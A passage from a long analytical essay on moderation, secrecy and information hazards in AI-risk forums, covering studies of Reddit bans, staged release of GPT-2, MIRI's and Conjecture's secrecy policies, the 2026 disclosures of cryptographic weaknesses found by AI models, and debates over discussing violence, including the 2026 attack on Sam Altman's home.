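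However, the study is about people. An influencer who loses an account can no longer produce new material for a large audience, but an idea can spread without its author. Roko's basilisk became famous even though Roko deleted his posts and left LessWrong.

### What happens after a forum ban

In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums, banned one devoted to ridiculing fat people and another devoted to racism against Black Americans. Critics feared that the members would take their habits to the rest of the site. Chandrasekharan and colleagues matched each member with a similar user of other forums the members had frequented, and counted hateful words in both groups' posts before and after the bans. Members who stayed on Reddit cut their use of such words by at least 80%. Use of these words did not change significantly in the forums they moved to.

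That 80% probably overstates how much people changed. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) point out in *Can hate speech be banned online?* that the earlier analysis included posts in the banned forums. A user who had posted slurs only in a forum that Reddit closed would drop to zero, even if he behaved the same as before everywhere else.

In a later and larger ban, in June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums but left their users' accounts alone. Using more than two billion comments, researchers found that these users wrote about 20% fewer slurs outside the banned forums after the ban. The drop also appeared when the researchers compared people within the same discussions, so it was not just due to users moving to politer places. The most active members of the banned forums wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on Reddit, and the researchers found no sign that they had rebuilt their forums on the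 site.

Some communities leave a platform altogether. Reddit banned a forum for "incels" (men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate) in 2017 and restricted one for supporters of Donald Trump in February 2020, and both communities moved to their own websites. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) compared the 120 days before and after each move. Daily posts fell by about 55% in the Trump community and 73% in the incel community, and fewer newcomers joined either. But among the Trump supporters' posts about their favourite targets, such as "leftists", the share that software rated as severely toxic rose by about 42% immediately after the move. The incel community showed no significant change on this measure.

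These bans seem to have achieved much of what Reddit wanted, at some risk of making one of the communities worse. The findings are harder to apply to a small forum about AI. Hate speech does damage partly through its volume, so a site that hosts 20% less of it has made progress. One reader of instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause harm, so reducing the audience by 20% could achieve almost nothing. Researchers can count slurs with word lists, but such lists would be little help in judging whether an argument about decision theory had spread. Hateful forums also give their members company, which is hard to rebuild after a ban, whereas someone can understand a dangerous idea alone.

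The studies of state censorship fit better in one respect, because they deal with what people know. But China's government restricts most of the media its citizens use, while LessWrong's readers can use the rest of the internet. Small inconveniences probably deter them too, but nobody knows how much a deletion would reduce the number of readers.

### Errors that stay uncorrected

A topic ban removes refutations along with the idea, so people who have already heard a bad argument may go on believing it. Defenders of a ban can reply that fewer people will hear the argument. Which effect is larger depends on how well the ban works and how convincing the refutation is.

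Suppose 1,000 people would read a frightening but false argument, and 5% of them, or 50 people, would believe it. If an open discussion then persuades 80% of the believers that they were wrong, ten are left. A ban with no refutation leaves fewer than ten only if it keeps the number of readers below 200. In general, a ban leaves fewer believers than open discussion only if the percentage by which it cuts the audience is larger than the percentage of believers the discussion would persuade.

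The threshold is lower if fewer believers see the refutation. If only half of them do, it persuades 40% of all believers to drop the idea, and the ban needs to cut the audience by just over 40%. The threshold is higher if the ban makes the idea more believable, as the basilisk ban did for at least one reader. The basilisk became so widely known on LessWrong that the ban can hardly have cut its audience by close to 80%.

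Better-informed members may not be able to make up for suppression by correcting the others in private. In the Beijing experiment, if a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small for the few students who already had uncensored access to inform the rest. The effect may be even smaller on a forum, where most members don't see each other daily as roommates do.

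None of this applies to a dangerous method that works, because it can't be refuted. When moderators suppress posts about such methods, the error that goes uncorrected is more likely to be their own. If they delete a harmless post because they misunderstood it, the people who could have pointed out the mistake never see the post.

### Self-censorship beyond the rule

People who are unsure what a rule forbids may also avoid saying things it allows. An author who values publishing a post at 1 and being banned from the forum at −19 should stay silent whenever she thinks the chance of a ban is above 5%, because at 5% the expected gain (0.95 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 19). If the moderators would ban only one author in a hundred, but many authors guess that their own risk is 10%, the rule silences far more people than the moderators intended. Stern and Hassid (2012) found something similar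 in China, where vague limits led cautious journalists to censor themselves.

Telling authors about a removal affects what they write next. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier study of Facebook, which removed some comments and notified their authors, and hid others. Authors notified of a removal became less likely to post similar comments. Hiding comments had no significant effect on behaviour. In two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, filtering changed what people saw but not how they behaved.

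Removing a post silently attracts less attention, but the author learns nothing and may post the same thing again. Telling the author can prevent that, but it may also make her hesitate over harmless posts on related subjects. Silent removal also discourages people from posting when they suspect it is happening. Large platforms have often denied "shadowbanning" (reducing the visibility of people's posts without telling them), and users have responded with theories about when it happens.

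The evidence from AI-risk forums is anecdotal. In the 2012 LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's deletion policy, one user cut short his complaint about the basilisk, and another wrote only that the policy upset him and that he could not quite explain why. Many others replied that the policy looked ordinary and benign. But a thread like this is a poor way to measure fear of moderators, since the most fearful people will not post in it.

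To check whether students were hiding their political views, Chen and Yang randomly split them into two halves. One half saw four harmless statements and a fifth, "I completely trust the central government of China", and reported only how many of the five they agreed with. The other half did the same with just the four harmless statements. The difference between the two averages gives the share of students who agree with the fifth statement, without any individual revealing an opinion on it. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government. When Chen and Yang asked the second half directly, 68.9% gave that answer.

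So the students were willing to be frank in a confidential survey, even in a country that censors heavily. They might have been less frank in public under their own names, which is how many people write on forums. LessWrong already surveys its users, so it could use the same method to ask whether they have withheld a post because of the moderators.

### Who leaves and who stays

One participant in the 2012 thread argued that free speech matters because it prevents "evaporative cooling". A liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape, and a group can similarly become more uniform as dissenters leave. Each departure makes the next dissenter feel more alone. Yudkowsky's essay on well-kept gardens describes a similar process, but in it the best members leave because the moderators do too little.

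Bans can make people leave. After Reddit closed the forum that ridiculed fat people, 21% of its members stopped posting on the site, compared with 10% of matched users. After Trump supporters moved from Reddit to their own website, the average member posted more. Those who moved had already been more active on Reddit than those who didn't, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues think largely explains the increase. This is close to evaporative cooling, although these people left with their community rather than in protest against it.

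After the 2020 ban, by contrast, the affected users stayed on Reddit and could choose from thousands of other forums under the same account, a choice that a dissenter on a small site doesn't have. One LessWrong user thought people worried too much about censorship on that site because they were picturing a government. He wrote that an online community is more like a bridge club or a supermarket, and that anyone who is unhappy can easily go elsewhere. This is a fair answer to the charge of oppression, but the forum still loses whatever the departing member would have contributed.

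Light moderation had caused no trouble on the mailing list everything-list in about a decade, and its owner wanted Yudkowsky to be similarly hands-off. The owner attributed their disagreement to differences in values or personality that argument could not resolve, and said he felt powerless to do anything about it.

His testimony slightly shifted the view of one commenter who had favoured firmer moderation. The commenter suggested that administrators may overestimate what their policies achieve, as parents and managers do. He or she also suggested that Yudkowsky had more reason to worry about appearances, because outsiders judged two organisations by what people posted on LessWrong. Another user, who had moderated a community himself, firmly agreed with the garden essay.

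Both accounts may be accurate, though the list's owner vouched only for the years when he was still paying attention. Whether moderation is light or heavy, the people who disliked it most have often left by the time anyone asks, so the remaining members tend to report that things are fine. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask the people who left, and nobody in the thread had done so.

### Hidden decisions and outside trust

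Critics worry that moderators will use their powers to hide embarrassments, as companies have tried to do through the courts. In 2009 the oil company Trafigura got a British court order that stopped The Guardian from reporting on the company's internal investigation into the dumping of toxic waste in Ivory Coast, or mentioning that the order existed. A member of parliament asked a question about the order, and Twitter users worked out the details. The order was lifted within days, but nobody knows how many such attempts have succeeded.

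Secrecy makes it hard to evaluate even decisions that most people would support. Reddit named only the ten largest of the forums it banned in June 2020. For the rest, it gave the first letters of each name and the average number of daily users, and it cut off access to their past comments. Di Lizia and Shevchenko had to reconstruct the list from these clues, and succeeded for the 112 forums with more than 100 daily users. Reddit may have wanted to avoid advertising the smaller ones, a sensible precaution against the Streisand effect, but the secrecy also prevented the public from checking whether each forum deserved its ban.

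LessWrong's 2012 policy gave its moderators full discretion over deletions. It stated that the rules did not oblige them to delete anything, and one reader suggested clarifying that the rules did not prevent them from deleting anything either, since their judgement was final. Another user complained that the policy did not mention a practice he thought was already in use, which let some people forbid particular critics from directly refuting their arguments. Moderators can answer that they have little to gain from abusing a volunteer role, which is probably true of most deletions but is least reassuring when the deleted post criticises the moderators or their employer.

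Outsiders who cannot see the reasons for a decision guess at them. After readers of the science-fiction writer Charles Stross had discussed the basilisk on his site, a LessWrong commenter argued that the ban had hurt the forum's reputation more than the idea had. Some of Stross's readers thought Roko had stumbled on the secret motive of Yudkowsky's institute. The commenter wrote that people already associate cults with hidden teachings, so hiding an odd idea seems to confirm that it is central to the forum. Worse, LessWrong's leaders claimed to be experts in changing their minds, yet they were persisting with a policy that had visibly failed.

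The commenter also found the basilisk no more disturbing than Iain M. Banks's novels, in which civilisations build virtual hells, but thought it unkind to press the subject on people it distressed. He felt sorry for Yudkowsky, who thanked him and said he had expected ridicule before he began his work.

Deletion can also protect a forum's reputation, because journalists may quote its most alarming post as if everyone there agreed with it, and few will check how many users voted it down. One participant in the 2012 thread thought LessWrong could answer such coverage by declaring itself an open forum that was not responsible for what its users wrote. That defence is stronger for a site that removes almost nothing, because once moderators delete ideas they dislike, outsiders can reasonably ask why they left the others up.

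## Holding back technical research

Authors and moderators have a better reason to keep quiet about a working method for breaking into hospital computers than about Roko's basilisk. People can test whether the method works, and it is obvious who would use it and who would be harmed, whereas nobody could show how the basilisk would hurt anyone.

Some of the technical findings that worry people on AI-risk forums, such as a flaw in popular software, would help an attacker. Others would help people build more capable AI, which is alarming if AI is already advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. This second kind of finding can lead to harm that nobody intends. Nonlinear's notes distinguish bad actors from careless ones, and a faster way to train AI systems could do the most damage at a well-meaning company in a hurry. The path from such a finding to a catastrophe is also longer and less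 clear than the path from a software flaw to an attack on a hospital.

Withholding technical research has drawbacks that silence about the basilisk did not. Researchers who work on the same problem with the same tools often find the same answer, so one team's silence may only delay its spread. Defenders also need to know about real dangers, because a hospital can't fix a flaw that nobody has told it about.

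### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, examines whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse it or to help others guard against misuse. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Defenders gain little if they already had it, if no good fix exists, or if the fix is hard to distribute to everyone who needs it.

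Publishing a software flaw is often better than keeping it secret. The company can usually write a patch and send it to millions of computers within days, and the prospect of publicity pushes slow companies to hurry. Security researchers commonly tell the company in private, give it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publish.

Suppose a few criminals know of a software flaw and exploit it twice a day, while defenders have never heard of it. If nobody discloses the flaw, there will be 730 attacks in a year. If somebody publishes it, attacks rise to 20 a day until everyone has installed a patch, and then they stop. Publication reduces the year's total if patching takes less than 36.5 days (730 ÷ 20). There would be 100 attacks if patching took five days, and about 3,600 if it took six months. Telling the company first is better still, because attacks stay at two a day while its engineers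 write the patch.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security, and that the balance of benefits and harms might be different in AI. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone, so research on imitating voices may help fraudsters for years before people adjust. A faster training method is even harder to judge, because it has no flaw to fix and gives stronger models to both safety researchers and careless developers. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted AI researchers to learn from many fields and write rules that suit their own.

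Fixes are slow in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. In their paper on biotechnology, Lewis and colleagues recommended that scientists think about the hazard before they start an experiment, estimate how much the result would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. The last recommendation allows partial disclosure, such as telling only vaccine makers or publishing a finding without the method.

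A biologist's laboratory, funder or journal can step in before a result is public. Someone who posts on a forum may have none of these, so the first person to review the post may be a moderator who finds it already online.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In 2019 OpenAI tried releasing a language model in stages. The model, GPT-2, could continue a passage of text fluently, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI released a version with only 124 million in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model in November. The time between releases allowed OpenAI to analyse the risks and benefits at each size, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

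A team at Cornell used the delay to ask people how credible they found text from the three larger versions of GPT-2. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the average scores as 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, in order of size. The largest version scored only 0.19 points higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. This was the right comparison, since people who wanted to misuse GPT-2 already had the 774-million-parameter version. But a developer who always compares a model with its own previous release can end up releasing a much riskier model through a series of small increases that each look harmless.

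Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and produced examples for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a usable system might need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If 100 posts out of 10,000 are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine-written posts, it will correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 495. OpenAI released the detector to help other researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help adversaries evade detection.

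The delay did little to stop capable teams. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and that the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. But some developers copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face decided not to release the large version, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the largest versions of its model, Grover.

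OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. The delay might have helped, or misuse might have gone unnoticed, but most likely the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice. He thought the field would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. The public gave up little for this practice, since it only had to wait nine months for a text generator.

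### Secrecy by default at MIRI

In November 2018 Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Its staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, who then led the institute, explained the decision in *2018 Update* (2018).

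MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts such as "optimisation" well enough for people to reason coherently about advanced AI. Soares used two comparisons to explain why this might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that users know how large a rounding error could be. It makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible. Probability theory does not by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but the people who invented machine learning depended on it. A theory of that sort could speed up dangerous AI along with safe AI. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which sort MIRI would produce, because the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear.

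Soares also believed that secrecy helped people think. He and other MIRI researchers had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues at once and consider its safety only if somebody wanted to publish it. The evidence consists of reports from people who already took the danger seriously, but it is plausible that they felt this way. Flinching away from unchecked ideas is the same self-censorship that vague forum rules can cause.

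Soares also argued that outsiders would lose little if MIRI withheld its research, because working AI researchers had no use for its theories. This is in some tension with his other arguments, since a theory that nobody uses can't speed up anybody's work. The claims are consistent only if the theories might become useful much later, but Soares conceded that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely somebody else was to find the same thing.

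MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers and judge their abilities, to get advice from scholars elsewhere, and to show donors that the work deserved their money. Soares expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed, and that its leaders were looking for more promising approaches. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure. They also can't learn from it, so another team may spend years on the same failed approach.

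*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes how a secretive institute could have been useful. If the best researchers all joined it and it was open internally, they could share ideas with one another and still keep them from everyone else. The list says MIRI had not lived up to this potential.

### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. Its founders came largely from EleutherAI, an online community that builds AI models in the open and had found hazardous information hard to handle. The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AI as capable as humans, such as a technique for training networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide its interest in techniques that others had already published, since that interest could draw attention to them. The policy excludes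 threats to Conjecture's own reputation, which is a sensible answer to the suspicion that companies cite hazards to hide embarrassments.

Conjecture labels every project "secret", "private" or "public". Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may share a private one with named groups, such as a partner organisation, and a public one with anybody. Conjecture treats LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum as public, so staff may not post private material there. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, knows about all the secret and private projects. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior manager, loses their job. If an outsider asks directly, staff should admit that they are keeping some things secret and explain why.

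Conjecture justified the lists with some arithmetic. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even if each person has a 99% chance, the figure is only 74%. For five people at 95% each, it is 77%, so a small group of fairly reliable people can do better than a large group of very reliable ones. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is doubtful if they gossip with the same friends.

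These rules make it much easier to keep a project secret than to publish it. Leahy has to accept a request for secrecy unless he can justify a refusal. Publication requires the agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders; Conjecture was still approaching candidates for the outside group when it released the policy. One overcautious member can therefore block a harmless paper, just as one overcautious moderator can delete a harmless post if moderators may act alone. A reader on LessWrong noticed that the rule gets stricter as more people learn a secret. This is backwards, because a secret is probably less worth protecting when forty people know it than when two do.

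Other readers worried that a coordinator busy with other projects could delay a decision for months. One complained that Conjecture had described a process but left out what he most wanted, a way to tell whether an idea is hazardous. The policy gives five examples and otherwise leaves this to the judgement of Leahy and the project's leader. Another reader asked for a report after six months on how the rules had worked, and remarked that Conjecture might find it difficult to write one without leaking something.

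### Secrecy between colleagues

The most detailed complaint about such secrecy came from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes the period before MIRI announced its policy, when many of her colleagues worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

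People around her also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when human-level AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the subject would bring the date forward. She later published similar work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. She wrote that the secrecy was hard to criticise because a person who may not discuss the limits on her speech has no freedom of speech.

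In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode, during which she believed she had destroyed parts of the world, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to solve several mental problems at once. But she also asked whether it was any surprise that she came to fear her own thoughts after more than a year among people who took seriously the idea that a blog post might end the world.

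The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the main cause of her illness. He attributed it and several other people's illnesses to a social circle that, in his account, recruited from people around MIRI and encouraged drug use and a deep distrust of institutions. The man at the centre of the circle disputed this. After the two spoke, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a group of related cases around 2017 and were still working out how it began. Taylor's post had a score above 200 before Alexander's comment. By the time she wrote her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, the post's score had fallen to 61 and his comment's score was 382. She took this to mean that readers thought he had discredited her.

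Neither those votes nor her own account can show what made her ill, since the drugs, the friends and the secrecy all came at once. The rule against asking colleagues about their work is easier to judge. Several commenters defended it as normal, noting that armies and intelligence agencies tell people only what they need to know, even within small teams, because any trusted person may let something slip. Others answered that researchers trying to outpace the rest of the world need to talk to one another. Taylor thought MIRI could have let people say that they had a secret project without saying what it was. She argued that knowing who had a secret would hardly help an outsider build AI.

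Taylor's suggestion is a good one, and Conjecture adopted a similar policy the following year, under which staff may generally say that they work on secret projects but nothing more. Her complaint is also compatible with what Soares reported. His researchers felt free in closed rooms because they could speak openly to everyone inside, while Taylor was describing secrecy among colleagues.

Conjecture recognised that keeping secrets is emotionally hard, particularly for young employees who have moved abroad and mostly socialise with colleagues. Two employees volunteered as confidants. But the company also wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who find secrets difficult, which gives a struggling employee a reason to say nothing. People who had done classified work for the US government described the same problem in the discussion of Taylor's post. Someone who reported a mental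 health problem could lose their security clearance, and some people lost their jobs as well.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Attackers therefore gained almost nothing, while designers learned what to avoid. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was then choosing replacements for its old ones.

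On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they had used, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

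The companies did disclose what defenders most needed to know. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, so anyone can protect a system by moving to those standards. Both companies rescheduled their own move, which had been several years away, for the first half of 2027. Attackers can also learn from the disclosure that the weaknesses exist and roughly where to look. But the companies could hardly have asked everyone to replace their cryptography early without giving a reason.

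The best argument for withholding the methods is that repairs are slow. A software company can patch a flaw in days, but banks, governments and phone makers may need years to replace their cryptography. In the example of the hospital flaw, a fix that slow made publication a disaster. But withholding the methods protects only the systems that are repaired before someone else discovers them. Two companies had already found weaknesses independently, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

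US officials had begun to act before the public knew about the companies' findings. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national-security systems to speed up the switch immediately. The Record reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to have continued it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

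The news site Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The Financial Times had reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but this did little to reassure Bitcoin's owners because its signatures rely on a different kind of cryptography. The companies had not named the algorithms, so investors had to guess which ones were weak.

Outside experts could not check the findings either. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that when researchers have a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, they can hand over the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. Subtler attacks are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to check that the theorem states what people think it does. For the December findings, the public has to rely on the companies and on governments that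 have seen the evidence, and those governments have their own interests. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other countries' codes. Because it learned of the weaknesses early, it could in principle use them before its targets moved to something safer.

Even so, the companies' decision was probably right, because the danger was specific and they told the public about a known remedy.

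### What the forums ask of authors

A researcher who makes a similar finding without a company's support will get little detailed help from the forums. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, called for common rules in "Needed: AI infohazard policy", a 2020 post on LessWrong's list of writing on the subject.

Earlier that year Ben Pace of the LessWrong team had explained part of his thinking in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies*. Somebody had asked whether he should delete a post that criticised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, in case it weakened public trust during the emergency. The post contained nothing an attacker could use. A moderator judging a technical result needs to ask different questions, such as who could apply it and how quickly anyone could fix the problem.

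Some users want much stricter limits than the forums impose. They think almost any idea about AI might help somebody build it dangerously, and would restrict AI research to private conversations between people who trust one another. This would keep the occasional dangerous insight from spreading, but it would also hide a great many harmless ones from newcomers and critics. The proposal assumes that a few people on a forum are likely to find what large companies with far more staff and computers would miss.

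Thane Ruthenis proposed a more modest rule in *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (2023). If someone tells a colleague an idea in confidence because they consider it dangerous, the colleague should not pass it on, even if she thinks it harmless. She may share it if she also learned it independently. The rule lets people ask for a second opinion without first agreeing about how AI will develop. A commenter said that decent people treat any secret this way. The exception is hard to apply, as Ruthenis acknowledges in a footnote, because a researcher who has heard an idea may move towards the same line of work, reach the idea again, and sincerely believe that she found it on her own.

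## Discussion of violence in AI-risk communities

A forum cannot keep the case for violence from its readers the way it can keep a dangerous method from them, because anyone who believes that AI companies may kill everyone can think of attacking them without help. Most people accept that force is sometimes justified to stop a killer. Someone who expects a company's next model to cause human extinction may persuade himself that the same reasoning applies to its staff. Even a small chance of saving eight billion lives can seem to outweigh a murder.

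This calculation leaves out the chance that an attack makes things worse. A company can replace a murdered executive, its rivals at home and abroad carry on, and politicians who might have listened to people warning about AI start to see them as a security problem. As one LessWrong user noted, most political violence by small groups fails miserably at its aims. Many people also think murder is wrong whatever the calculation shows, and those who believe they have found an exception are usually fooling themselves.

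Few people on these forums dispute any of this, but they disagree about whether someone who does should be allowed to say so there and get an answer.

### The 2012 rule

In late 2012 a LessWrong user published a post that, in one reader's description, openly advocated violence against specific people. The author withdrew it after some discussion. Yudkowsky then proposed letting moderators delete anything that advocated or "asked about" violence against "sufficiently identifiable real people or groups", along with any reply detailed enough for readers to picture the violence. A broader clause covered breaking laws "that are actually enforced against middle-class people", such as kidnapping laws but not marijuana laws.

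Yudkowsky argued that discussing violence makes it more likely and makes LessWrong look bad. He also argued that the forum would lose little by deleting discussion of a proposed crime, because if the crime is a bad idea, discussing it promotes a bad idea, and if it is a good one, only a fool would discuss it on the public internet. A critic replied that people often discuss a plan because they do not yet know whether it is good or bad. Yudkowsky's second argument is much stronger against planning a crime than against asking whether a crime could ever be right, and he seemed to accept a distinction of this kind. Philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, implies that people should rob banks to give to charity. Yudkowsky would leave that objection up but delete a post about a bank in Missouri that looked easy to rob.

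Yudkowsky wanted the policy partly so that he could point to it when critics said his institute's ideas implied violence against AI researchers. He complained that these critics had invented the suggestion. One user replied that someone who asserts X, and also that X implies Y, cannot complain when people attribute Y to him. Another asked whether the policy would cover a discussion of using "all means necessary" to make an AI researcher withhold work from the military, and Yudkowsky said it would.

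Many objections were about vague terms. Users asked how identifiable a target had to be, and whether the rule covered war, abortion, corporal punishment or communism, since communists often argue for revolution. One suggested working out what the rule would have forbidden 250, 100 and 50 years earlier. When the discussion turned to slavery, a defender of the rule said an abolitionist would have been stupid to stand in the town square and shout his plans for freeing slaves. Someone replied that it would not have been stupid to argue that freeing them, even by force, was right. Their distinction between announcing a plan and arguing for a principle is clearer than the one in Yudkowsky's proposal.

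Other users disliked a rule that forbade one side of an argument. One complained that people could debate kidnapping for charity only if moderators deleted everything in favour of it. Another expected readers to overrate the forbidden arguments because they would assume nobody censors weak ones. Yudkowsky's provision on replies made this worse, because moderators might delete a detailed rebuttal along with the post it rebutted.

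A third user imagined a blogger, suspected of antisemitism, whose post receives a comment calling for the murder of Jews. A careful refutation from the blogger would reassure this user more than a silent deletion. Many readers would react the other way and ask why the comment was still there.

The thread contained one report of an effect on somebody's behaviour. A user said they knew a person who had fairly seriously considered suicide after reading an earlier LessWrong post on the subject. Others had talked this person out of it for the time being, but the user thought the danger had risen permanently. The report was second-hand, but most of the thread discussed effects that nobody had observed.

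The user who wrote the withdrawn post suggested less conspicuous wording, under which moderators "at their discretion" could remove comments that seemed to advocate illegal activity. This would read like standard website boilerplate, and users could not invoke it to force a deletion. Another user pointed out that Yudkowsky might also have avoided the row by telling that user the post was stupid and asking everybody to drop the subject. Yudkowsky instead added a rule on violence to that year's deletion policy.

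### A treaty enforced by airstrikes

In March 2023, Time magazine published an article by Yudkowsky that called for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI models. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics have since quoted the line as a call for violence.

The podcaster Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, defended the article in April 2026, days after the attack on Sam Altman's home. He was debating John Alioto, an AI engineer who considered the article violent rhetoric that had helped bring about such attacks. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira compared the proposal to any other strictly enforced treaty, in which governments use force only as a last resort and nobody gets hurt unless somebody breaks the agreement. Both men condemned lawless violence, and Alioto said it made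 no sense to blame Shapira for other people's crimes.

Alioto objected that Shapira was misstating the article, and he was right on one point. Yudkowsky's threat extended to countries outside the agreement, which would not have broken any promise. Bombing such a country would mean starting a war with it, and readers may well find that alarming. But Shapira has the better case on the narrower question a moderator has to answer, because the article urged governments to adopt a policy and did not give a private reader with a grievance anything to act on. A rule strict enough to remove it would also remove most arguments for military action against another country's nuclear programme.

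### The attack on Altman's home

According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. the man reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

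Police found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on Moreno-Gama. The document listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors, and part of it dealt with "our impending extinction". According to Villalobos, he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. Moreno-Gama had apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

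After an attack on an AI company, federal prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. They would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). California's charges include two counts of attempted murder. Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press that the defendant pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May.

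His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). By July she was saying he had been in acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. A judge then scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

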